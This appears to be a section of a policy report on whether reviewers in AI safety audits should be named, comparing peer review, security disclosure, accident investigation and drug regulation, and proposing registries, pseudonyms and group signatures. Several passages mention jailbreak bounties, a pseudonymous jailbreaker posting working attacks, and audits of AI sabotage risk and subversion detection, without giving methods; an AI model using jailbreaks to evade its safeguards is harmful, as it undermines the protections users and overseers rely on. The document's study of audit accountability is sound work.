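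If signing remains optional in AI auditing, signed findings will probably be milder than unsigned ones, as signed reviews were at Elsevier. That difference wouldn't show that signing makes auditors timid, and a long list of satisfied signatories wouldn't be evidence that most reviewers approve of a model.

### The OpenReview leak

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers as journals do. Most of the large conferences review papers through OpenReview, a non-profit platform. It supported more than 1,300 conferences and workshops in 2025, according to *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (2025). ICLR, one of the large conferences on OpenReview, publishes the reviews of every submission but not the reviewers' names.

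In August and September 2025, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people involved in such conferences. About a third of reviewers already feared that they could be identified from a published review. Most said that publication didn't change how critical they were, and among the rest, twice as many said they became harsher as milder. But among the reviewers who most feared being identified, 26% said they became less critical and 17% said they became more critical. People may not report their own behaviour accurately, but fear of losing anonymity does seem to make reviewers more lenient.

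Only 24% of the survey's respondents were comfortable criticising a paper under their own names if they had not been asked to review it, while 44% would do so only anonymously. Still, 61 of the 494 people who left a final comment suggested naming reviewers, or at least those who broke the rules most seriously.

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and write a summary judgement of each paper. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then, somebody had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, about 45% of the total, and the data were circulating. Early the next morning, ICLR found that a commenter had publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reports that the bug also exposed names at other conferences, including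 ACL, KDD and ICML.

ICLR investigated and found that, immediately after the leak, people who were neither authors nor reviewers of the papers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. In March, ICLR (2026) said that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR did not say in either account how many of the conference's 18,054 reviewers were affected, so the leak shows that such pressure happens but not how common it is.

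ICLR had to assume the damage went back further, because there were reports that someone might have exploited the bug as early as 11 November. It stopped the discussion between authors and reviewers and restored every review and score to its state before that discussion began. It also gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody who had seen the leaked names would know whom to influence. OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who had spread the data, and ICLR rejected the papers of members who had taken part in harassment or collusion. ICLR later reported that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. This suggests the repair worked overall, though it doesn't show that every decision was right.

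The leak did less damage elsewhere. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the leak exposed a chair's identity on nine papers. The organisers had no evidence that the authors had looked up the names, but they replaced those chairs, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation for a negative verdict. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers had been exposed. ACL threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked data, and NeurIPS promised its maximum penalties for harassment or retaliation.

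*Who Pays for Open Review?* reports that some people on social media drew the opposite lesson from the leak and called for fully open review. They have a point, because a system that promises secrecy can fail suddenly, and reviewers who expected to be named would at least have been prepared.

The leak is better evidence of harassment than anything from AI auditing itself, where the fear had rested mostly on conjecture. It also involved many people from the same profession. But these reviewers had been promised anonymity and lost it while they could still change their scores, which gave others a reason to threaten or bribe them. Once an audit report is final, a threat can still punish the reviewer but can't change the finding, so publishing a reviewer's name with the final report would be safer than announcing it when the audit begins.

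That precaution doesn't protect the reviewer from the developer, which usually knows who is on the team while the text is still a draft. ICLR could undo any improper influence because it had a copy of every review from before the discussion. METR similarly published its first review of an Anthropic report alongside the revised one.

Anonymity may also fail without a leak. *ECHO* (2026) argues that the text conferences routinely publish during review can help reveal who wrote an anonymous review. If that is right, each new finding by a pseudonymous auditor like the invented Halyard gives a determined developer more writing to compare with signed work.

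### From authors to AI developers

Journal reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers who can turn down an invitation without penalty. If signing makes an extra 12% of them refuse, the BMJ can ask someone else, since general medicine has a very large pool of experts. AI evaluation has no such pool, and for some tests there may be hardly anyone else to ask. But evaluators employ their reviewers, who might not feel free to refuse. A signing requirement could then lead reluctant reviewers to write milder reports instead of declining the work.

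A journal reviewer also only advises the editor, who usually has more than one review and can adjust for one that seems too kind. If signing makes all reviewers somewhat more lenient, the editor can require stronger praise before accepting a paper. But an AI auditor's conclusion often goes straight to the public, and readers who see only one audit can't tell whether its author has softened it.

Journal reviewers and AI auditors differ most in whom they criticise. An unhappy author may hold a grudge, or may one day review the reviewer's own work, but rarely has the means or a contract to sue over a bad review. A developer has lawyers, a confidentiality agreement and control over future access. After the BMJ opened its reviews, it asked authors and reviewers to report in confidence any harm from the policy, and it received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that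 the size of the field may have helped, because feuds are less likely when people seldom meet again. AI evaluators deal with the same few companies repeatedly, so the trials probably understate the pressure on them.

The trials nevertheless suggest that the pressure comes mainly from the author knowing the reviewer's name. In the psychiatry trial, reviewers were more lenient when the author would learn their names. In the later BMJ trial, the author knew the reviewer's name either way, and the prospect of the public learning it too made no significant difference. If auditors of AI models respond the same way, any leniency that comes from the developer knowing who they are may already be present in today's unsigned reports.

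## How do security researchers, accident investigators and drug regulators handle names?

Journal reviewers mostly criticise their peers. Security researchers, accident investigators and drug regulators publish unwelcome findings about large companies and government agencies, so their position is closer to an AI auditor's. In all three fields, readers can judge a finding by more than the critic's name. Other people can repeat a security researcher's attack, accident investigators have legal powers, and drug regulators publish their disagreements.

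### Credit for a security flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. If the maker doesn't, the team publishes anyway.

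Someone then describes the flaw in a public advisory, and a "numbering authority" enters it in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. The authority is often the software's maker. Microsoft, for example, numbers the flaws in its own products, so a company may write the official record of a criticism against it. The CVE Program requires a number, the affected products and versions, and public references. Much else is optional, and SC Media notes that this includes credit for the discovery.

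A record can also specify what each credited person did. lmodel's *Enum*, a third party's copy of part of the CVE format, lists roles such as finder, reporter and analyst (the person who checks whether the flaw is real and how severe it is). The list of personnel in an Illinois audit report may not include this detail. According to lmodel, the name field accepts a "name or description" of up to 4,096 characters, so "Halyard" would be as valid as "Ellen Marsh".

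GitHub, where many programmers publish code and advisories, asks people who report security flaws to accept a credit before it displays their names, according to a message that Greg KH (2026) quotes in *Re*, on a security mailing list. The message complained that GitHub's machine-readable records omit the credits. Greg KH, a Linux maintainer, replied that almost all the fields are optional, then concluded that he was talking to a bot. He may have been right, but anyone could check the public records for the missing credits, so it hardly mattered whether a person or a bot had written the complaint.

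### How an alias earns trust

Many companies offer bug bounties, which are payments for reports of security flaws, through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. On HackerOne, a hacker chooses a username, tests products a company has listed and sends in a report. The company tries to reproduce the flaw, then accepts or rejects the report. HackerOne collects tax details before the hacker can receive any money. This combines pseudonymous attribution with a sealed identity, because the public sees the username while the platform holds the legal name.

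On HackerOne, accepted reports add to a username's public score and worthless ones reduce it. After a few years, a company can see that an alias's reports are usually right without knowing who is behind it. In June 2025, the top name on HackerOne's US leaderboard was XBOW, an AI system whose makers checked its reports before submitting them. XBOW had no degree or career history, but its score was credible because companies had confirmed its findings.

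The weakness is that the company being criticized decides whether to confirm a report. If it wrongly rejects one, the hacker loses the money and the points. The hacker can ask the platform to mediate, but the company is the platform's customer.

Readers need little trust in the person who found a flaw if others can reproduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true if it comes from an unknown alias and a 90% chance if it comes from a famous researcher. Somebody then follows the instructions and the attack works. If a real flaw would pass this check 95% of the time and a false claim 1% of the time, the chances rise to about 98% and 99.9%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to about two.

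Readers can't check a judgement about overall risk in this way. A stranger can't follow a list of steps to see whether METR was right to accept Anthropic's view of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The reader still has only the original 30% or 90%, so it matters a good deal who made the judgement.

Northfield's pathogen finding falls in between. One harmful answer proves that the safeguard can fail, whoever obtained it. The claim that it fails on 30% of realistic requests depends on how Marsh chose the requests. The test is also harder to repeat than a test of ordinary software, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer may have changed the safeguard since. A failed attempt to reproduce the result would therefore be weak evidence against it.

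### Lawsuits against researchers

An alias offers little protection once the other side knows who is behind it. In 2024, the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued David Leroy Ross, who used the name Connor Goodwolf in public. Criminals had stolen data from the city, and its mayor had said the data were encrypted or corrupted, but Ross showed journalists that the data included readable personal information about residents. A judge temporarily barred him from sharing the data. The city later dropped the suit, and he accepted permanent limits on what he could release.

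Researchers who use their own names face lawsuits too. In 2013, Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop Flavio Garcia and other academics from publishing a paper about a weakness in car immobilisers. The paper came out two years later with one sentence removed.

These cases show that the threat is real, though not how common it is. In a survey that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2016, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents chose to take part, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented. Many companies have since promised not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules. AI testers are still asking for this protection.

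### AI bug bounties

AI bug bounties follow the usual pattern until it is time to publish. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, covered ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI set ten questions about biology and chemistry and offered the top prize to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all of them, a result that was easy to verify.

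But participants in that OpenAI programme had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. A successful attack would produce no public advisory, and the attacker would become known mainly within OpenAI. The secrecy makes sense for a prompt that extracts advice about weapons, but it means the public must rely on OpenAI to learn whether anybody won.

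Pseudonyms work for testers who publish. A jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator built a following by posting working attacks on new models, and TIME put the alias on its 2025 list of influential people in AI. Readers didn't need Pliny's legal name because they could test the prompts themselves.

However, developers pay bounties only for the kinds of flaw they have chosen. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, would not have qualified for a jailbreak bounty.

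### Accident investigators and their board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and publishes its findings under its own name. An investigator-in-charge leads each investigation. The airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge can take part as "parties", but must follow the agency's rules. According to guidance from the NTSB (2024), the investigator-in-charge tells the parties at the start that they must not discuss the investigation in public and that any breach will count as a serious infraction. In AI audits, by contrast, the auditor usually needs the company's permission to speak.

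Staff then analyse the evidence, sometimes after a public hearing. At the end of its hearing on the crash of UPS Flight 2976, the NTSB (2026) said its staff would write the final report, including the probable cause and safety recommendations, and present it to the Board in public. The Board has five seats. According to the NTSB, the President nominates each member and the Senate confirms them for a five-year term.

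The Board's meeting of 27 January 2026 shows whose names the public learns. It concerned the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac River a year earlier, which killed 67 people. Homendy, who chairs the Board, introduced her fellow members by name and told the audience that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*). The first slides identify Brice Banning as the investigator-in-charge (Banning, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). One member, Tom Chapman, withdrew because of a conflict of interest, which he explained publicly at the meeting (paulross, *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations*).

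The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision partly to failures by two parts of the US government, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Army. Banning led the investigation, but the finding is the Board's. A 1998 edition of *Title 49* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the product of an investigation as "Board conclusions".

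The NTSB also publishes a file of factual reports, on subjects such as engines or weather, under the names of the specialists who wrote them. Readers can therefore see who established the facts and who voted, while the agency as a whole takes responsibility for the analysis of those facts.

A Board member who disagrees can add a signed statement to the report. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the Board did not list the pilots' fatigue as a contributing cause. Deborah Hersman, who then chaired the Board, accepted the report but wrote in a concurring statement that fatigue had contributed. Staff investigators have no similar right, so a disagreement they lose before the draft reaches the Board may never become public.

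American law makes it fairly safe for accident investigators to appear by name. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can issue subpoenas, so an airline that dislikes a finding can't end the board's access to the next crash. Nobody can use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and its staff may testify in such a lawsuit only about facts, not opinions.

The agency is less independent of the President. Local 10's *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025) reports that the administration removed the vice chair without warning. Whatever the reason, the vice chair's fixed term gave less protection than it appeared to.

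Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has no board, so its reports have no votes or dissents. It is part of the Department for Transport but investigates independently. Its 1990 report on the Lockerbie bombing named the inspector responsible, M. M. Charles, but the shorter reports in its bulletins usually carry only the branch's name. Under international rules, other countries that took part in an investigation may comment on the draft. If the branch doesn't adopt a country's comments, that country can have them attached to the report under its own name, not an individual's.

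### Reports that nobody can trace

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can also report a hazard to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) without their names reaching the public or, in most cases, their regulator. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, dates the system to an agreement between NASA and the FAA in April 1976. The process has several steps:

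1. The reporter writes their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form.
2. NASA stamps the report with the time, and at least two analysts read it to identify the hazard.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, according to a briefing by ASRS.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify a person or a company, and returns the strip to the reporter.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA sends alerts to people who can fix the problem.

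The returned strip proves that the person reported. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and filed within ten days, the FAA normally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. Reports about crimes or accidents are an exception. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older edition of the rules, says NASA passes those on to the authorities without removing the names.

ASRS goes further than sealing a reporter's identity, because NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name and then has no name left to leak. According to NASA, the system has collected over 1.4 million reports and never breached a reporter's identity. NASA runs the system, so this is its own claim, but a breach would have been hard to keep quiet because a pilot penalized over a report would have had good reason to complain.

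FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits NASA's position as an outsider that has no reason to filter reports to anyone's advantage. A company that collects its own employees' reports might suppress the embarrassing ones. A 2025 NASA filing describes both the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and a similar system that NASA runs for railways.

Confidentiality doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a report. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the January meeting, says several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners before the Potomac collision, but the FAA had largely reviewed them one at a time. A speaker named Price told the Board that FAA staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

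NASA (2021) says that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of enforcement. A similar system would be a poor way to publish a critical finding about one AI developer, because NASA removes the company's name along with the reporter's. The public would learn that some developer's pathogen safeguard fails but not which product to distrust, and many readers would guess at the developer because there are so few at the frontier.

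### Drug reviewers who consent to be named

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it must also publish its experts' doubts. The U.S. Code (2011) requires it to release a summary review within 48 hours, unless the text needs redaction. The summary must record critical issues and disagreements, both with the company and within the FDA's team, and explain how the team resolved them. If the drug's active ingredient is new, the FDA must also publish a larger "action package" within 30 days. For other drugs, it must publish the package after the third request.

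The U.S. Code (2020) still requires the FDA's package on a drug decision to name every official who took part and "consents to have his or her name included". An FDA scientist can therefore remain unnamed while the agency publishes their criticism. But readers can't tell whether an unnamed official refused consent or had no part in the decision.

At the FDA, neither managers nor the reviewer may change a scientific review once it is final. The FDA had adopted this rule before Congress made it law. Its *MAPP 6020.8* (2002) calls a review the reviewer's own work and requires superiors who disagree with its major conclusions to record their disagreement in a separate review or an addendum. In 2020, the FDA statistician Tristan Massie found that the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough. The FDA approved the drug the following year, and Massie's objections are still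 public under his name.

A vaccine decision in 2025 shows the rule working when the superior wants to be stricter. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* reports that FDA scientists concluded in April that Novavax's vaccine was suitable for everyone aged 12 or older. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, limited it to people over 64 and others at high risk, and explained why in a memo. The FDA also released a memo in which Edward Wolfgang, who chaired the review team, wrote that Prasad and an aide to the commissioner had requested the change.

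Prasad titled his explanation of the decision on Moderna's vaccine "CENTER DIRECTOR OVERRIDE MEMO". A government spokesperson called it a distortion to say that he had overruled the scientists. Readers can compare the memos and judge for themselves, although the publicity didn't stop Prasad from getting the outcome he wanted.

The record of disagreement has become less detailed in one respect. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, FDA reviewers from different disciplines used to write separate reviews, but in June 2019 the agency announced a change to a single joint document. The group asked for the individual reviews of Balversa, one of the first drugs reviewed under the new system, and sued when the FDA didn't respond. The FDA then said it had no such records. Its template for joint reviews has room for differences of opinion within the team, but a pharmacologist who must agree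 on the text with colleagues may soften it before it is final and the law protects it.

The duty to publish an action package also applies only to approvals. Similarly, in its trial, the BMJ posted reviews only of papers it accepted. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (June 2026) reported that a former acting head of the FDA's drug centre had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block a drug, without documenting the evidence for her decisions. If the FDA had approved the drug, it would have had to publish the disagreement. Because she blocked approval, the public learned of the disagreement from a memo that her successor chose to write.

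The FDA has also started publishing its rejection letters. It says the letters include the company's name, but that it removes trade secrets and personal private information. Fierce Biotech reports that the agency paused real-time release of the letters in April 2026 and later resumed it. Industry had objected to how the FDA redacted them.

### Europe's named dissenters

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) doesn't ask dissenters for their consent before naming them. Each EU country appoints one member to the agency's committee on human medicines, and the committee can add as many as five experts. Under the agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), one member, the rapporteur, evaluates the drug and writes the assessment. For a new drug, a co-rapporteur criticises that report or writes a separate one. The committee tries to reach a consensus, but if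 it can't, an opinion needs the votes of more than half of the voting members.

Members of an EMA committee who disagree with its opinion must give their reasons in writing. The opinion names them and includes their reasons as an attachment, which becomes public. This exposes the dissenters more than the majority, whose members can share responsibility for the collective text. But the dissenters are appointed decision-makers, comparable to NTSB Board members, and the rule doesn't extend to every scientist who helped the rapporteur. The FDA's consent clause covers officials at any level who took part in a decision.

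Two other rules make it harder for a company to put pressure on a dissenter. Committee members other than the rapporteurs are supposed to avoid contact with the company during an assessment and must report any that occurs, while the rapporteurs' meetings with it require minutes. If the company asks the committee to re-examine its opinion, the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance document on voting* delays publication of the dissenters' names until that process is over. The company therefore can't use the published names to lobby critics while it still has a chance to change the result, a protection that the machine-learning reviewers whose names leaked from OpenReview didn't have.

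These rules determine what the public gets to read. They don't tell us whether members dissent less often because their names will appear.

### Which of these supports AI auditors have

Other laboratories can reproduce some AI auditors' tests of public models by running the same questions, but they mostly can't reproduce findings when the evidence is private, as in the Hugging Face investigation, or too dangerous to publish.

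| Arrangement | Names the public sees | What else readers can rely on | Do AI auditors have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | The finder's name or alias, if the record gives credit | Others can repeat the attack | For some tests of public models |
| NTSB reports | Lead investigator, Board members and any who dissent | Legal power to obtain evidence, and no veto for the companies | No, access depends on the developer |
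| ASRS reports | Nobody | NASA's independence and long record of secrecy | No comparable body |
| US drug approvals | Officials who consent | Reviews that nobody can alter, and a record of disagreements | Partly, for disagreements with the developer |
| EU drug opinions | Rapporteurs and dissenting members | Dissenters' written reasons | Not as a general rule |

External AI auditors don't have the NTSB's legal independence. Even government institutes such as UK AISI rely on developers' cooperation to test models before release. A non-profit like METR can refuse payment and negotiate better contracts, but it can't compel a company to hand over a transcript.

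AI auditors come closest to the FDA's practice when they publish their disagreements with developers. METR published its objections to both versions of Anthropic's report, much as the FDA's summary must record disputes with the applicant. Disagreements within METR's own team rarely appear in public. Apollo's and Transluce's terms give them some protection from OpenAI, but such terms don't help a reviewer like Marsh if Northfield's director overrules her. If she were an FDA scientist, the director couldn't change her final review.

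## What rules could make reviewers accountable without publishing every name?

Reviewers are accountable if somebody, not necessarily the public, can identify them and penalise bad work. A regulator or registry could hold the name of Ellen Marsh, the invented microbiologist, and penalise her if she grades dishonestly. Published proposals for AI auditing contain parts of several such rules. The details below about registries, file numbers and complaints are hypothetical unless attributed to a named source.

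### Six candidate rules

**The lead auditor could publicly sign for the whole audit.** Brundage and colleagues lean towards this in a footnote, writing that lead auditors' signatures "may also be appropriate" for AI because they have improved financial audits. The accounting evidence is more mixed. Elsewhere they suggest that people who recently left a developer could work on audits as subcontractors with a narrow task, but not as leads. If both ideas were adopted, these former employees would do part of the work but only the lead would sign, so readers wouldn't see the names they most need to check for conflicts of interest.

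**The institution signs and publishes a conflict statement for every team member.** Northfield would sign the report, which would describe each reviewer without a name, for example "Reviewer 3, microbiologist, worked for another frontier developer until last year and owns shares in it". Readers would learn about Marsh's shares, but a statement this detailed would let many people in the field work out who she is.

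The statement should also cover the organisation's own dealings, because a list of staff shareholdings might not mention an offer to buy the organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

Reviewers could sign with a **lasting pseudonym** verified by a registry. The registry would confirm, for example, that "Halyard" is a microbiologist, and vouch for the alias's record. It must also limit each person to one alias. Otherwise, someone whose findings are right only half the time could publish three findings under each of eight aliases and expect one alias to have a perfect record by luck.

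**A sealed identity.** Readers see only a file number, and the registry opens the file on grounds that it has published in advance.

Under **delayed naming**, the report appears without individual names, which are published after a fixed period. Twelve months would be reasonable, because a model that led the field at the time of the audit would by then be about to drop out of the frontier, as Brundage and colleagues define it. The developer would have less reason to fight over an old model, and the reviewer would eventually get credit. But people deciding whether to use the model now wouldn't know who the reviewer was, and a vindictive employer could still retaliate once the name came out.

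One rule would require every reviewer to sign unless the registry accepts evidence of a threat to their safety, an exception European law allows for financial auditors. The registry should decide, not the developer or the evaluator. The exception would have to exclude fear for one's career, because nearly every reviewer could qualify on that ground, so it would do little about retaliation by companies.

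| Rule | What readers can check | Who can impose sanctions | How exposed the reviewer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public signature by the lead | The lead's career and past audits | Evaluator, clients and any accrediting body | Lead fully, others only to people who know the team |
| Institutional signature with conflict statements | The organisation's record and each person's declared interests | Mainly the evaluator | Depends on how detailed the statements are |
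| Verified pseudonym | The alias's record and whatever the registry confirms | Registry, by withdrawing the alias | Low at first, but rises with each finding |
| Sealed identity | Whatever the registry confirms | Registry | Low, unless the file leaks or the subject gives the reviewer away |
| Delayed naming | Little at first, the full name later | Evaluator at first, then anyone who can act on a name | Low at first, then full |
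| Default naming with a safety exception | Most reviewers' names | Evaluator, clients and any accrediting body | Full, apart from people under threat |

A regulator can combine these rules. It could, for instance, make the lead sign in public and seal the identities of everyone else.

### How a sealed identity would work

The registry would keep a file on each reviewer with their legal name, qualifications, past employers, financial interests and the findings they worked on. A reader who sees "file 414" in a report could ask the registry whether that reviewer has a relevant degree and whether it has ever sanctioned them. The registry should answer only a short, fixed list of questions, because someone who could ask anything would soon identify the reviewer.

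Reviewers need to know in advance when the registry may open a file. A workable list might be:

- credible evidence that the reviewer invented or knowingly misreported a result;
- credible evidence of a financial or personal interest that the reviewer didn't declare;
- a court order;
- the reviewer's own request.

An honest mistake shouldn't be grounds for revealing a reviewer's name. If reviewers could lose their anonymity because a careful test gave a misleading result, they would have nearly the same reason to stay silent as reviewers who must sign. The registry also shouldn't open a file just because the developer disputes the finding or a journalist wants to know who wrote it.

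When the registry opens a file, a small panel could read it, hear the reviewer's answer and impose any penalty in private, publishing the name only if it finds deliberate deception. Each year, the registry could publish how many files it opened and on what grounds, so outsiders could notice if it began opening them too readily.

A central list of names can leak, as OpenReview's did. One precaution is to split the list between two bodies, so that one knows which person has each file number and the other knows which findings belong to each number. An attacker would then have to breach both to learn who criticised whom. NASA's aviation reporting system avoids the problem by returning each reporter's name and keeping no copy, but a registry that kept no names couldn't punish anyone.

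No such registry exists for frontier AI, and it would need an owner that reviewers trust. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose is the obvious candidate, because it would already have the power to fine auditors, revoke their accreditation and refer serious cases for enforcement. They want several governments to appoint its board, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Holding sealed names would be an extra task for it.

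### Why favourable findings need the same rule

Suppose evaluators publish 24 favourable audits and six critical ones in a year, and a rule requires reviewers to sign only the critical ones. A recruiter at an AI company who wants to avoid critics can then identify them from the signatures alone. If reviewers have to sign all 30 audits, a signature no longer identifies a critic, and the recruiter has to read the reports to find out who was critical.

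A rule requiring signatures only on critical findings would also produce misleading records. A reviewer might examine 20 models, rightly criticise five and approve 15, six of which turn out to be dangerous. The reviewer's signed findings would be correct five times out of five, but their full record would be 14 out of 20. The unsigned approvals are the more worrying part for the public, because people rely on them.

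It would also be hard to decide which findings count as critical. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic could call that review favourable and a journalist could call it critical, both with some justification.

The simplest solution is to settle who will sign before anyone knows the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, so they can't adjust these to fit their findings. The same registration could state whose names will appear. After a harsh verdict, the developer then couldn't start insisting on names, and a nervous evaluator couldn't remove them.

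### Dissent inside a joint report

A collective signature hides disagreement, but a rule can reveal some of it. The AI Evaluator Forum has asked developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to state which of the company's key claims they reject and why, but doesn't mention disagreements among the reviewers.

Northfield could handle these in four steps:

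1. Before the draft goes to the developer, each member of the team records whether they accept each main conclusion.
2. Anyone who rejects one may write a page explaining why.
3. The lead may reply to that page but can't edit or remove it.
4. The developer reviews the dissent under the same redaction rules as the rest, so it can't black out the majority's evidence and leave the dissenter's intact.

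Suppose Paul Okafor, an invented statistician on the team, agrees that the model gave usable help with 12 of the 40 pathogen requests but thinks few real users would word their requests so expertly. The report would print his argument and state that five reviewers accepted the conclusion and one did not. Readers could then weigh his objection, which the report might otherwise have reduced to a vague caveat.

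If Okafor must sign while his colleagues remain anonymous, he becomes the only named member of the team. Because he sides with the developer, people may suspect that he wants a job there. A dissenter who thinks the report is too soft risks retaliation instead. Okafor should be able to sign or to use his file number, with the registry confirming that he belongs to the team. To keep minor quarrels out, the right could apply only to objections that METR would grade as critical, those that would probably affect a key conclusion.

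### When an unsigned finding is signed in effect

Suppose a team of six reviewers includes one chemist. Its report says that a model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons, and the evaluator publishes the team's names but not who wrote each finding. If specialists write 95% of the findings in their own subject, a reader who guesses that the chemist wrote this one has a 95% chance of being right, compared with one in six for a random guess.

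With several equally plausible chemists, the chance of a correct guess is 95% divided by their number:

| Who could be on the team | Number of chemists | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 6 | 1 | 95% |
| Team of 12 | 1 | 95% |
| Team of 12 | 2 | 48% |
| Team of 12 | 4 | 24% |
| Any chemist on a register, with no team list published | 20 | 5% |

Adding six more programmers would not make the chemist harder to identify. Adding a second chemist halves the odds of guessing the right one, but an employer who wants no trouble may then avoid both, even though one had nothing to do with the finding. The last row offers real protection, but only if the world has 20 chemists who can do this work. Brundage and colleagues note that some audits need deep expertise in fields such as chemical and biological weapons, and the pool of qualified people may be much smaller.

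The evaluator could also pool findings. If the report said only that the safeguards had failed in at least one of three fields (chemistry, biology or cybersecurity), and each field had one specialist, a reader's best guess at who made the finding would be right about a third of the time. The evaluator could tell the developer privately which safeguard to fix. But hiding one name this way would keep the public from learning which danger the model poses, which is a serious loss.

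Readers could make the same guesses about real audits. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI and signed its announcement "Apollo Research Team". According to Mowshowitz, Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect subversion. Someone who knew the six and their earlier papers might guess who led which part. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a risk report among outside reviewers by subject, which would leave fewer candidates for each part.

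Published team lists would also weaken a lasting pseudonym. Suppose Halyard is one of 20 chemists, and each of Halyard's audits publishes the real names of Halyard and three others chosen at random. After one finding there are four suspects. After two, there is a 58% chance that only one name appears on both lists, and after three, the chance that only one name appears on all of them is above 92%. So the long record that makes an alias useful can also expose the person behind it. If the audit reports in Illinois print their lists of personnel, a reviewer who uses an alias in them won't stay anonymous for long.

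These odds hardly matter to the developer, which usually knows who is on the team. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI often approves the team's members, and Anthropic could hardly enforce its ban on close personal relationships without knowing their names. If the companies have employees watch embedded evaluators work, an observer might even see who wrote which finding.

Because the developer knows who the reviewers are, anonymity protects them mainly from the public and from other employers. Even then, the developer has to be discreet, since one of its managers could tell a manager at another company. A contract could restrict the names to the staff who check security and conflicts of interest, though a breach would be hard to prove.

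### Group signatures

Group signatures, a cryptographic tool, can do part of a sealed registry's job. An ordinary digital signature is a code, attached to a file, that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. *Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) introduced a version in which one member signs for a group. Anyone can verify that a member signed but not which one, and an appointed party can reveal the signer if necessary.

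Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi (2025), in *Nicknames for Group Signatures*, set out the usual roles. Applied to a group of accredited auditors, they would work like this:

1. An "issuer", perhaps the accrediting body, admits Marsh to the group, and she receives a secret signing key.
2. She signs the pathogen finding with it.
3. A reader uses the issuer's public key to confirm that an accredited auditor signed the text and that nobody has altered it.
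4. If a dispute meets the agreed grounds, an "opener" uses a separate key to identify her and produces a mathematical proof.
5. A "judge" checks the proof.

The proof is the main advantage over a paper file, where a dishonest registrar could write anybody's name. In a sound scheme, the opener can't attribute the signature to an innocent member. Cryptographers call such a false accusation "framing", and Chen and Pedersen designed a scheme that protects each member against it unconditionally.

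Camenisch's *Efficient and Generalized Group Signatures* describes another version, which lets the group define coalitions whose members can sign together. A rule could then require Marsh and a second biologist to sign a finding jointly. Quispe and colleagues describe an earlier type in which members can later prove that a signature was theirs. With that type, Marsh could stay anonymous during a product launch and claim credit when she felt safe.

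Group signatures still require members to trust the opener. *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) points out that members stay anonymous only as long as the group's manager chooses not to reveal them. A court could also order the opener to use the key. Ring signatures, a related tool, have no opener, but then nobody can identify a reviewer who invents results.

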